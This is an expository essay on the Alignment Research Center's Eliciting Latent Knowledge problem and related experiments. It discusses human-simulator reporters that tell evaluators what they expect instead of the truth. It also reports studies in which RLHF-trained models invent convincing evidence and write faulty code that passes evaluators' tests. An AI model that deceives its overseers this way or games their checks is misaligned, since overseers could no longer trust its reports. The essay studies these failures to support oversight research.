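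Christiano's rule of penalising only unambiguously worse answers is hard to apply to probabilities. If a reporter gives the diamond a 10% chance of staying in the room and it stays, that one outcome doesn't show 90% was the better answer. Christiano and colleagues do not consider this a basic obstacle, since developers can estimate the probability by drawing many samples from the predictor.

All of these methods would move the labels closer to the 980 correct ones in the example. They would not put the 20 missing scenarios back into the training set with the right answers, because someone would have to know what happened in them.

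### A human operator who knows the trick

In the first of three strategies ARC considers, a trusted person operates the vault's controls and tries to fool people watching the video. The operator, rather than the viewers, then supplies the labels, because the person who sets up a deception knows what happened even if nobody watching can tell.

Christiano and colleagues imagine a camera with a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could find by looking. The operator happens to think of vulnerabilities 7, 9 and 42, and uses number 9. A watcher thinks of vulnerabilities 12, 17 and 90, sees no sign of them, and concludes that the camera is working. The operator labels the camera as tampered with. A reporter that simulates the watcher gets this case wrong, and the direct translator gets it right.

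The breaker replies with a reporter that uses only ideas people already have, but uses them more thoroughly than any watcher would. It checks for all hundred vulnerabilities, finds the ninth, and gives the operator's answer. It can't check every possibility in every case, so it does the best it can. For instance, if an operator encrypts a message, a watcher with the same knowledge might need an impossibly long time to decrypt it.

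ARC argues that a reporter that does its best with human concepts is good enough to match the labels. If the predictor correctly forecasts a normal-looking video, it must have identified the vulnerability that the operator used, and this reporter can identify it too. If the predictor missed the vulnerability, the translator also gives the wrong answer. The translator therefore has no advantage on any case in this training set.

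The two reporters give different answers when the vault's AI uses something that no person understands. For example, it might corrupt the computer's memory through a physical effect in the transistors, under conditions that look harmless to people. The translator reports the tampering because the predictor represents it, while the other reporter misses it because it has no human concept for recognising it.

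An operator could conceivably carry out the same attack by accident, but this would not help with the labels because she would know no more than the watchers about what she had done. Her advantage came from planning the deception, so it covers only deceptions that people can plan.

### Assistants that speed up science

People who lack the concepts could learn them. ARC uses "doing science" to mean all the ordinary ways people improve their understanding of the world, from reading books to running experiments. AI assistants could do much of this work and pass on the results. An operator who had learned about the transistor effect could then use it to tamper with the camera, and label the case correctly. A reporter limited to people's original concepts would get that case wrong.

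Amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling are ways to train such assistants safely. ARC assumes that these methods succeed, and that the assistants do science effectively and report the results as honestly as their abilities, time and resources allow. Christiano had already studied obstacles to amplification and debate, and he thought the most severe difficulties were those that arise even under this assumption.

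In the counterexample, the predictor learns by gradient descent, which can make any change to its parameters that improves its forecasts, even if nobody could explain the change. The assistants have to find knowledge that people can follow. Some knowledge may take less computation to learn by gradient descent, and some may take less for the assistants to find. ARC sees no reason to expect both methods to produce the same knowledge from the same amount of computation.

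AlphaFold is an AI system that predicts the shapes proteins fold into. Christiano and colleagues find it very plausible that a more powerful successor would cost much less to train than a model that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does. They imagine a future in which large networks make the best biological predictions, but people understand little about these networks except that they predict well.

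Suppose training the predictor takes 100 units of computation, and assistants would need 300 to teach people everything it has learned. A competitive solution can use only a little more than 100 units in total, so the evaluators will learn only part of it. The bad reporter reasons as well as it can from the best human-understandable picture possible with that much computation. People and their assistants would find all its answers accurate on the training cases, but it fails when the vault's AI exploits something outside that picture.

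Unlike the operator's case, this counterexample depends on the requirement that a solution be competitive. It also requires that groups of people doing science need more resources than gradient descent to learn some things, which ARC calls plausible but does not claim to have shown. A builder could defeat the counterexample with a good argument that such groups can use similar resources to learn whatever gradient descent learns, but ARC did not see how to make that argument.

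### Searching for the beliefs that predict best

If gradient descent is the more efficient way to acquire knowledge, people might adopt what it finds. Imitative generalisation is a speculative method for doing this. It builds on Christiano's earlier idea of "learning the prior", which *notes on learning the prior* treats as instructive but not as a complete plan.

The method has three steps, as Christiano and colleagues describe it:

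1. Define a space of possible changes to a person's picture of the world.
2. Train a model to predict what forecasts a person, with AI assistants, would make if she adopted a given change.
3. Search for the change that leads to the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes that she finds improbable.

If z is a proposed change, v_i the outcome in the i-th video and a_i the information available beforehand, the search looks for the z with the highest score:

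score(z) = log P_H(z) + Σ log P_H(v_i | a_i, z)

The first term measures how plausible the person finds the change. The second adds up how well she would predict the videos if she accepted it.

Suppose z is the statement "reading one memory location repeatedly can corrupt its neighbours", and she gives it a one-in-a-million chance of being true. With logarithms to base 2, the first term is about −20. She gives each actual outcome a probability of 0.5 without the statement and 0.9 with it, a gain of about 0.85 per video. The total gain is 17 after 20 videos, which is too small to offset the penalty, but 85 after 100 videos, so the search would then favour the change.

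This is meant to get past the previous counterexample, because the evaluator no longer has to discover the predictor's knowledge through science. The search finds the best set of beliefs it can within the same budget, and an operator who adopts them can label attacks that no feasible amount of science would have revealed. The penalty also uses people's sense of what is plausible, which ordinary gradient descent does not.

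ARC expects the method to face serious practical difficulties but again sets them aside. It assumes the search works and returns the best model of the world possible within the budget, then asks whether a person could use that model to say where the diamond is.

### A model of the world with no diamond in it

An ontology here is the set of basic things and properties someone uses to describe the world. An evaluator's ontology contains diamonds, robbers and cameras. ARC hopes imitative generalisation would add to it, for example by teaching the evaluator about transistors while leaving her idea of a diamond intact. In the worst case, though, the model that predicts best contains none of these familiar things.

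The penalty for improbable changes may not prevent this. With the figures above, a million videos would bring a gain of about 850,000, enough to outweigh almost any initial implausibility. The evaluator would then have an excellent way to predict what the camera will show, but she could use it to label only the camera's images. It might be even worse if the word "diamond" remained in the new model but meant something else, because she might not notice.

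In the standard example of such an ontology mismatch, people think in terms of solid objects, while the AI's model contains only atoms and empty space. Christiano and colleagues find this example useful but do not expect that particular mismatch. An AI might also predict events using abstract principles about societies that never mention individual people's beliefs. They worry most about a messy model that people would not recognise as a set of abstractions at all. In 2021 they pointed to large language models, whose internal structure researchers could recognise only in part. They thought familiar concepts might account for the rest, but that some of it might have no short explanation.

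In its prize contest, the Alignment Research Center told entrants that ELK seems particularly hard when the mismatches between an AI's model of the world and a human's can be arbitrarily severe. But some questions remain meaningful despite such a mismatch. Suppose an AI describes the world as constantly changing physical fields, and its owner asks whether she is looking at the same chair as a minute ago. If nobody has touched the chair, the AI should say yes, even though its model contains no lasting object corresponding to the chair. If someone secretly replaced it with a copy, saying that the same chair had been there all along would be plainly false.

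Other questions have no clear answer. If the evaluators believe that bad air causes influenza and the AI knows about viruses, it is unclear how the AI should answer questions about bad air. The question about the diamond is more like the one about the chair, because it has a definite answer that the evaluator does not know how to find in the new model.

Christiano and colleagues leave open the possibility that someone could find it. They compare the situation to aliens who simulate our universe giving us the simulation's code and enough computing power to run it. People might need tens of thousands of years to discover those rules by themselves. If they could run the code, they could look for the parts that correspond to everyday objects, and the right correspondence might become obvious in a few years.

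If people could reliably recognise the right correspondence, developers might use that ability to define a loss for training the reporter. ARC wants a description of how people could do this for any model they might receive, even if it took them a long time. Without that description, the evaluator and her assistants still have a model that predicts very well and some questions they can answer confidently, but a reporter trained on those answers may again be a human simulator.

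None of these counterexamples proves that training will produce a simulator. Predictable label errors favour the simulator, and correct labels can fit both reporters equally well, but a training procedure with a strong enough preference for the translator could still produce it in either case. Labels alone guarantee honesty only if they cover cases in which every bad reporter goes wrong, and ARC knows of no practical way to obtain such labels in the worst case. Christiano and colleagues conclude that developers must also make training favour the direct translator. Because many reporters can match the labels and still behave badly elsewhere, they think this preference has to depend on a reporter's parameters and computation as well as its answers.

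## The assumptions behind the argument and who rejects them

ARC's conclusion that developers must make training favour the direct translator depends on four premises:

1. The model knows something relevant that it could express in human terms.
2. Evaluators cannot learn it for themselves at a competitive cost.
3. Training may settle on the human simulator.
4. Researchers should reject a method that fails in even one possible world.

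If the first assumption is false, the translator has nothing to report. If the second is false, developers can rely on better evaluators, and if the third is false, they can rely on ordinary training. The fourth is a rule for research, so someone can reject it without disputing any of ARC's claims about AI.

### Signs that a model knows something

Christiano and colleagues do not expect a formal definition of knowledge until someone has solved ELK. Instead they list seven signs. If all seven are present when a model gives answer A, they take this as strong evidence that it knew another answer, A′, was better. In the undetectable theft, the question is whether the diamond is still in the room, A is "yes" and A′ is "no". The signs are:

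- The question is plainly about something in the world, both in this case and in every relevant training case.
- The two answers are very different.
- The fact in question has effects that people can observe and roughly understand.
- The model understands how people use the relevant words, including in hypothetical cases, and answers correctly where people can work out the answer.
- The fact matters to the model's main task, so the best output would be different if the fact were different.
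- Some feature of the model's computation tracks the fact and improves its performance by doing so.
- In this particular case, because of that feature, the model's output fits the real world much better than it would fit a world where A was the better answer.

ARC does not know how to test for these signs in an arbitrary model. Someone could also agree that a model shows all seven and still argue that it does not really know, and people would then have to use their own judgement. The list is therefore most useful in hypothetical cases, where ARC can specify what the model contains.

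Even in the vault example, the last sign fits some questions better than others. Without the picture in front of the camera, the same theft would have shown an empty pedestal and the predictor's forecast would have been wrong, so the forecast depends on the picture. But once a flawless picture is in place, the video looks the same whether or not the thief takes the diamond, and a predictor trained only on video gains nothing by working out what he does next. The owner can avoid this difficulty by asking whether the camera shows what is really in the room. If the answer is no, she has enough reason to reject the plan.

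Accurate forecasts can also come from a model that lacks the knowledge people want. In *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020), Alex Flint imagines a society that has machine learning but not Newton's laws. It trains a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and the network predicts them well. Flint presumes that the network has in some sense discovered Newton's laws, because they are the most compact way to make such predictions. A commenter replied that people had predicted positions in the sky since ancient times without those laws, so the network might do the same, in which case even an honest reporter could not state the laws.

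### Plain questions with definite answers

ARC limits the first premise by asking only for "narrow" elicitation. The model has to answer questions that already make sense to the person asking and whose right answers would be clear to anyone who understood what had happened. It does not have to teach that person new concepts, and it may describe events as chance when the person lacks the concepts for them.

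The model does have to be right about why things look normal. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number from 1 to 10, and he says "7" because tiny machines in his brain influenced a neuron. An observer would attribute the choice to randomness, and ARC accepts the same answer from the model. Now suppose Alice asks for the capital of France and a machine in Bob's brain makes him say "Paris". The observer assumes that Bob remembered a fact he had learned, and the model would be plainly wrong to agree.

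The same reasoning applies to the replaced chair. Suppose someone replaces it one tiny piece at a time between 7:05 and 7:06. People might disagree about whether it is still the same chair, and that question may have no definite answer. But there is a definite answer to why it looks the same. It looks the same because someone chose matching pieces, not because nothing has happened to it.

Miasma, the bad air that people once blamed for disease, lacks the first sign on ARC's list because the word does not clearly refer to anything. ARC would not reject a training method over a wrong answer about miasma, but ARC still thinks some answers would be better than others. If ten guests fall ill with influenza after a party, the model should say that miasma was present, because something real causes this pattern and "miasma" is the evaluators' word for it. If someone poisoned the guests instead, the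 model should say there was no miasma, even though the evaluators might infer that there was.

One reader objected to Christiano's argument about inaccessible information that there may be no single fact about what Alice is "really thinking", in which case no method could get a model to report it. Narrow elicitation also avoids this objection, because it concerns questions that do have a single answer, such as where a diamond is.

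Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow answers are enough to use powerful AI safely. If AI keeps people safe, they can leave the harder questions to their wiser future selves. For example, a person could use narrow answers to compare her possible selves tomorrow, choose one who has eaten over one who missed a meal, and let that self make the next choice. Small errors could build up over many steps, but people already run this risk whenever they make choices that affect who they become. The approach also assumes that it is relatively easy to keep people safe and fairly happy while an AI pursues complex plans.

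### The cost of catching up

The second premise rests largely on ARC's comparison between a system that predicts how proteins fold and one that explains why. ARC's intuition is that the explainer would take much more compute to train, but it gives no measurements to support this.

The premise may fail in some fields. If an AI understood the world through a new fundamental physics, ARC thinks science might be unusually likely to beat gradient descent. Developers might also use gradient descent only for narrow subjects, such as the behaviour of transistors, and rely on human understanding of everything else. ARC sets this possibility aside because it wants to prepare for a world where broad, incomprehensible models are extremely useful and quick to build.

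The evaluator's assistant could also share a network with the AI it checks. In December 2022 Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, described to Christiano a planning AI that learns to plan years ahead while its supervisor can judge only the next day. Christiano asked what would teach the planner this skill without also teaching the supervisor, since in the simple scheme they were discussing, both were outputs of one network and received the same data. He worried instead that the planner might understand a plan's consequences while the supervisor failed to use that understanding in its answers. A shared network can thus easily give the assistant access to the AI's knowledge, but getting the assistant to report that knowledge is still the ELK problem.

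Developers could also accept using more computation. In the earlier example, a developer who uses 400 units of computation instead of 100 can teach her evaluators everything the predictor knows, so she does not need ELK. But larger models might need more than four times the original computation, whereas ARC would ideally like the extra computation to grow more slowly than the amount the unsafe model uses.

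An easier option is to refuse any plan that people cannot understand. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Christiano gave the example of an AI that justifies its design for a particle accelerator with a physics argument people can't follow. Someone who always refuses such designs permanently gives up a large range of things the AI could do. In 2020 he compared relying on what people can check to running a company entirely by trials that measure easily checked quantities. The company's code would become impossible to maintain, its customers would lose patience, and its research would stop. He feared that people who managed AI this way would lose out to AI systems that took everything into account.

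This part of the argument depends on how other developers behave. If they all accepted the extra burden, or all waited for science to catch up, none would fall behind by being careful. In 2022 Christiano expected concern about AI to lead to a delay of three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and one to two years in his median scenario where things go badly. He thought longer delays would be hard for political and institutional reasons. Whether one or two years would be enough depends on how much slower science is than gradient descent, which the protein comparison does not show.

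Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who reviewed Christiano's argument about inaccessible information, thought it likely that safety and performance inherently conflict. Debate and amplification work through stand-ins for what people want, such as what would convince a judge, whereas an AI whose goal is to make paperclips can use everything it knows to reason directly about paperclips. In Kosoy's reading, Christiano hoped that unlocking inaccessible information would remove this disadvantage for safe AI. She thought any method for doing so would probably create a new weakness or reduce performance in another way. She hoped instead for a period when aligned superhuman AI was in use and dangerous AI was not, so that safe AI would need to stay ahead only long enough to set up a defence.

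### Whether honest answers come easily

Christiano's 2020 argument gives a reason to expect the third premise to hold more often as models improve. A model that predicts what Alice will say would need extra machinery to describe her thoughts honestly. It may be much simpler for the model to learn to treat every question as asking which reply its trainers will score highest, which it can already answer.

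A weak model does not understand its trainers well, so simulating them may score worse than answering honestly. Christiano expected simulation to score at least as well by the time models reached human level. If he is right, honest answers from a weak model are poor evidence that a stronger one will also be honest.

Christiano and colleagues attribute two hopes to people who expect AI alignment to work out in practice. The first is that ELK will be easy even for extremely intelligent AI. Models trained on questions people can answer may also answer harder ones honestly, or researchers may find another practical method, such as interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. Severe mismatches between human and AI concepts may never arise. ARC finds it plausible that AI systems will think largely in familiar concepts, but does not believe anyone knows enough to be confident.

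Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, took a position close to this hope in his response to Christiano's 2020 argument. He often thought of alignment as approximating what a person would say after thinking for a long time, which works only if human reasoning stays reliable far beyond the cases people can check. Shah thought it reasonably likely that AI systems would inherit the same reliability. The main danger would then be an AI that reasons well in pursuit of the wrong goal. His view does not rule out a human simulator, because an AI can reason correctly about what people will believe.

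Much current research pursues this hope, at least indirectly. The blog post *returning to arc* sorts the large majority of alignment research into three categories, one of which is understanding and shaping how models generalise from their training. The post calls this a promising set of bets but warns that they are highly correlated. Very capable models might work out what training rewards and do that, however developers arrange the details, in which case all of these approaches would fail together. The human simulator is a simple example of such a model.

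Flint concluded that developers should not leave the outcome to training at all. He described machine learning as defining a large space of possible programs, setting up a test, and searching for a program that does well on it. He compared this to a chopstick factory where one department makes chopsticks of every shape and another sends back only a score for each. A test of only a model's answers cannot show whether the model is honest. He argued that people have to look inside the model to see how it reaches its answers, and that they should design more of the system themselves, as engineers do with aircraft and microwave ovens.

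Christiano agreed that the success of design elsewhere was a reason for hope, but pointed out that search was far outperforming design in AI. He thought the gap might close once AI systems could do the designing, and saw his own job as preparing in case it did not. A commenter who worked on an AI architecture with a readable, hand-written learning algorithm added that all the problems of AI safety remained very hard there, including inaccessible information. Even a system that people fully understand at the start becomes harder to understand once it has read a book. Flint accepted that a well-designed system would probably still use search to understand the world and make plans.

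### Planning for the worst case

A developer could accept the first three premises and still use a method that fails only in unlikely cases. Christiano and colleagues object that such a method might fail with little warning as AI improves.

ARC also argues that a method for the worst case could be easier to find than one for realistic AI. Researchers can use very simple examples and test many ideas on paper in the time it would take to run one experiment, and the stricter aim leaves fewer ideas to consider. Many machine learning researchers had told ARC that this kind of theory lacks good feedback and is too weakly connected to real risks. ARC shared many of these concerns but thought that precise counterexamples gave it enough feedback to make progress.

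In 2021 ARC worried that researchers might be unable to study such failures until the danger was close. In his 2022 exchange with Alfour, Christiano thought researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking in the laboratory in advance. If deceptive models became a problem, he thought there was a better than even chance that researchers could study them early too. Researchers could also look for methods that had no particular reason to fail just when AI became dangerous. Alfour doubted that laboratory results would carry over to systems that act in the real world. The case for rejecting a method because of one invented example is weaker if advance testing can reveal more.

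ARC does not apply its rule to emergencies. If someone gave it a powerful AI with very little time to prepare, it would train many different reporters and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. ARC expects this to make the AI much safer but does not claim that it works in every case.

In December 2021 Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to ELK is possible, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change ARC's understanding of the problem. He and his co-authors at first thought the central difficulty was finding any loss that favours the translator over the simulator. By the time they published, several of their ideas seemed to handle the simplest version of that problem, and they were no longer sure that any fundamental difficulty remained.

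Later comments give only indirect evidence about these forecasts. On the blog of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), one researcher described ARC's conceptual and theoretical progress in 2025 as the fastest since their first internship there in 2022. But ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate a model's chance of catastrophic failure from its internal structure, so fast progress does not necessarily mean that ARC is closer to training an honest reporter. Tom McGrath, who has studied how the game-playing program AlphaZero represents human concepts, doubted that much of the later work on solving ELK was useful and thought it often reinvented existing methods.

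The second hope that ARC describes does not require a worst-case solution. ELK might become a serious problem for superintelligent AI, but developers could choose to train only weaker systems. Debate or recursive reward modelling would break these systems' work into pieces that people can understand, and interpretability might reduce the risk of deception. The weaker systems would then help people reach a safer position, for example by solving alignment.

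Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan also relies on assisted oversight. *returning to arc* offers some support for the second hope with a guess that existing alignment and control methods have a 20–30% chance of failing before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Even if the methods last until then, the weaker systems would also have to be good enough at alignment research by that time.

Christiano and colleagues think work on ELK would help this plan too, because it could show how far to trust debate and when it is unsafe to train an AI on a subtask by results alone. They also expect AIs that do research to be better at some parts of the work than others, and to need close supervision. A proposed solution to alignment may be very hard for people to check, so ARC wants to do as much of this research as possible before anyone has to hand it over to AI.

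## Whether trained models copy their evaluators' errors

Researchers need experiments to learn which reporter training will find, and they can run them on tasks with known answers. They train a model on labels that contain mistakes and check which mistakes it repeats. A model that repeats all of them behaves like a simulator of whoever made the labels. If the model answers correctly where the labels were wrong, it must have drawn on something besides the labels.

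### A strong student with a weak supervisor

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published an early experiment of this kind. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a small language model in the evaluator's place. They first fine-tuned this model, the supervisor, on correct answers, which means that they trained it further on one particular task. The supervisor then labelled new examples, with some mistakes, and the researchers fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on its labels. They also fine-tuned a copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. This last score is the ceiling. The share of the performance gap recovered is

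(student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

The fraction of the performance gap recovered is 0 if the student does no better than its supervisor and 1 if it does as well as it would have done with correct answers. In an image recognition test, for example, the supervisor classified 56.6% of the images correctly and the student 64.2%, while the student's score with correct answers was 74.9%. The student gained 7.6 points out of a possible 18.3, so it recovered 41.5% of the gap.

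The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but the margin varied greatly by task. On 22 sets of language questions, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost nothing with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% with supervisors close to their own size. On the third task, predicting which of several ChatGPT replies people would prefer, which is a standard step in training an assistant, they usually recovered only about 10%.

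A student can fall short of the ceiling because it copies its supervisor's errors or because it makes its own. To separate the two, Burns and colleagues measured how often student and supervisor gave the same answer. If the supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student must repeat the supervisor's wrong answer on at least 10% of questions. In the experiments, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the students copied some errors.

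The students also copied more of their supervisors' errors as training went on. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered roughly another 5 percentage points of the gap on the preference task and 15 on the language questions, but a developer needs the correct answers to find that moment. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a theoretical account that fits this result. It derives upper and lower bounds on the student's error, finds that the main limits come from the supervisor's quality and the training objective, and warns against training long enough for the student to fit the supervisor's mistakes.

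Larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller students did. This seems encouraging, since Christiano had expected simulation to become easier as models improved. But Burns and colleagues caution that their set-up may understate the problem. The students' pretraining did not teach them to predict the errors of a small model, such as the ones that supervised them. A very capable language model should be able to reproduce human errors easily, because it is pretrained to predict what people write.

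### Errors that a student can predict

To see how much this matters, Burns and colleagues built supervisors whose mistakes were either easy or impossible to predict. They trained simple classifiers, as both supervisor and student, on the numerical features that a mid-sized model computes from science questions. When the mistakes were easy to predict, the supervisor used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly. The student was barely more accurate than its supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor far more often than the supervisor was right.

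When they then placed the same number of mistakes at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they added random mistakes to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student filtered out the random mistakes but kept the systematic errors, so it ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been before they added the random mistakes.

The comparison of losses predicts this, since only errors that a simulator can foresee give it an advantage. An error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to what a student will learn. An evaluator who reliably falls for a good fake is more like the first supervisor than the second.

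Adding a regulariser to the loss can reduce the copying. Burns and colleagues used one that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median share of the gap recovered on the language questions rose from about 25% to nearly 80%, and the student repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few cases the student matched the truth better than the labels it had trained on. The regulariser helped little or did harm when student and supervisor were close in size. It also rewards confidence in whatever answer the student already leans towards, so it would not obviously help if a student leans towards what people would say.

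Burns and colleagues also ran a test that resembles ARC's baseline strategy of training only on questions people can answer with confidence. They trained models on correct answers to easy chess puzzles and tested them on harder ones. The models did well across the whole test set, but their improvement faded as the puzzles got harder, and on the hardest they did no better than before this training, and sometimes slightly worse. Every training label was correct, so copied mistakes cannot explain this failure. On the language questions, by contrast, large models that had seen only easy examples often did well on all of them.

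### What human approval teaches a model

Small models make different errors from people, so experiments with human evaluators come closer to ARC's concern. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard reward-model training that recursive reward modelling extends. They used two models of about seven billion parameters. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

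The researchers trained the first model in two ways, with a reward model based on people's ratings of similar arguments and with one based on the general preferences of visitors to a public chatbot website. They rewarded the programming model when its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem, to imitate people in a pilot study, who had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. Afterwards, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each of the first model's answers, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

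| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

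Approval rose in all three cases while the share of correct outputs hardly changed. The evaluators worked at least as hard when they judged the trained models. They used their full three minutes on the passages, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

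The trained models had become better at passing people's checks. When answering questions about the passages, they invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test that evaluators wrote during the study, though the model had never seen those tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the official tests for its problem. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its fault was easy to find.

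In the vault example, these models behave more like the search for plans, which favours whatever looks good on camera, than like the reporter. The study also doesn't show that the models had latent knowledge that their outputs were wrong. Wen and colleagues measured whether outputs were correct, not whether the models could tell, and a small model that cannot solve a programming problem has no correct solution to withhold. The evaluators worked alone and under time pressure, so the results don't directly show how people with AI assistants would perform. They do show that ordinary training on human approval can unintentionally widen the gap between what is true and what evaluators believe.

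### Labels that the model finds for itself

Jiaxin Wen also led a project that does without human labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, begin with a pretrained model, one that has learned only to predict text, and a collection of unlabelled examples. They then search for the set of labels that makes the most sense to the model as a whole. Each set D gets a score:

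U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures mutual predictability. For each example, the model is given all the other labeled examples and assigns a probability to that example's label. P(D) is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem that are both labeled "true". α sets the balance between P(D) and I(D).

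Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the search builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example, new or already labelled, and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the rest.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent alternatives and takes the one with the best score.
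4. It keeps the change if the total score goes up. Occasionally it keeps a change that lowers the score, but less and less often as the search goes on.

Four claims can serve as an example: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on a software test is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. To be consistent, the labels must mark one claim in each pair as true. Given the label that honesty is more harmless than lying, the model can easily predict that correct code is labelled more harmless than cheating. Labels that favour honesty in one pair and cheating in the other are harder to predict from each other, so they score lower.

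A Llama 3.1 model fine-tuned on its own labels judged solutions to school mathematics problems with 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for the same model fine-tuned on correct labels. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy was 90.9% with the model's own labels and 92.0% with correct ones. On a third task, deciding which of two replies was more helpful and harmless, accuracy was 68.0% with the model's own labels and 65.5% with labels from human annotators.

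These three tests provide different evidence about human simulators. The third measured success by the majority view of four people, so it cannot distinguish a model that judges well from one that predicts people's judgments well. TruthfulQA is more informative because the popular answer is often wrong, and the search did not settle on popular belief. However, these misconceptions are well documented, so a model could do equally well by predicting what a well-informed person would say.

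A fourth test used blog posts whose authors had stated their gender. Given one post by a man and one by a woman, human annotators identified the man's post only 60% of the time. The model reached 79.7% with its own labels and 80.5% with correct ones, while a model that relied on human-labelled examples did much worse. The search therefore brought out an ability that the model's evaluators lacked, without their help.

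Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored about as well as an assistant trained with Anthropic's human labels. It scored higher on conversation and safety but lower on mathematics and coding. However, another model assigned these scores. When the researchers tested the reward models directly, the one built on 5,000 human comparisons did better than the one built without them.

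The method should fail when the model has no strong concept that matches what people want. To demonstrate this, the researchers made up a person who prefers any poem containing the word "sun" and asked the model only which poem was better, and it did no better than guessing.

A more worrying failure for ELK is that the search might find a strong concept other than truth, such as what most people believe. Labels that record those beliefs would also be easy to predict from one another and could be free of contradictions. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes methods like this as a form of regularisation that favours behaviour with a short overall description, and argues that this is the best available choice when labels are scarce. Whether these methods lead to honesty then depends on whether honest answers have a shorter description than predictions of people's answers.

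### Tests with a tempting wrong concept

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, looked for this failure. They tested several methods that use no labels, or only labels for an easy task, including some that read a model's activations. They used a related method that needs less compute in place of the 2025 search. In this method, the model labels some examples, uses those labels to guide another round of labelling, and repeats this several times. Earlier work had found that its labels are about as accurate as those from the search.

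In one test, the model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, and a character in the prompt agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered it by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. The character's opinion apparently affected the model more than these surface features did.

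Another test used public political statements, each marked for accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt was about accuracy, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' leaning better than their accuracy. The methods had found a real and consistent property of the statements, but not the one specified in the prompt.

Canavan and colleagues also varied the training examples. Almost all the computer commands a monitor sees in practice are harmless, so they trained some methods on sets with 1% malicious commands or none. They scored each method by the chance that it would rank a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one, where guessing gives 0.5. Only one method scored above 0.75, a classifier trained on correct labels for an easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers. It reached 0.87 with a model of 70 billion parameters but only 0.67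 with one of 8 billion.

The last test mixed mathematics with political value judgements that have no agreed answer. The methods were about as confident on the value judgements as on the mathematics, so their confidence would not warn an owner that the model had nothing definite to report. Combining several predictors, or adding labels from an easy task, helped in some tests but not reliably. The researchers admit that some of their data is artificial, particularly the mixture in the last test.

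### Telling the model how good its evaluator is

Developers often know something about how their labels go wrong. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, August 2026) proposes putting this knowledge into the prompt. Each training example comes with a description of the evaluator that produced its reward. After training, developers describe a better evaluator than any they had, and hope the model behaves as that evaluator would want.

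In their arithmetic test, a user adds two one-digit numbers and asks a model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whether the answer is right. Half of the answers are wrong. The reward depends on a number s, the evaluator's suggestibility:

- If the user is wrong, the model earns 1 for saying "incorrect" and s for saying "correct".
- If the user is right, the model earns 0 for saying "incorrect" and whichever is larger, 1 or s, for saying "correct".

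During training, the suggestibility s varied evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, and the prompt stated it as a percentage from 33% to 100%. After training, the researchers set the stated suggestibility to 0% and compared the result with a model that saw no percentages and one that saw shuffled, meaningless percentages.

The rate of false agreement was 47.9% for the model without percentages, 47.6% for the one with shuffled percentages and 21.6% for the one with correct percentages. Accuracy was 51.5%, 48.4% and 73.8%, respectively. These are averages over nine runs, and the runs with correct percentages varied widely. Six learned to follow the percentage, while three kept agreeing with the user much as the model had before training.

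The reward explains part of the difference. Since s averages 1, a model that doesn't see the percentages earns the same on average whether it answers honestly or always agrees. Both policies also score equally well for a reporter trained on clean labels. A model that sees the percentages can do better than either policy by correcting the user when s is below 1 and agreeing when it is above 1.

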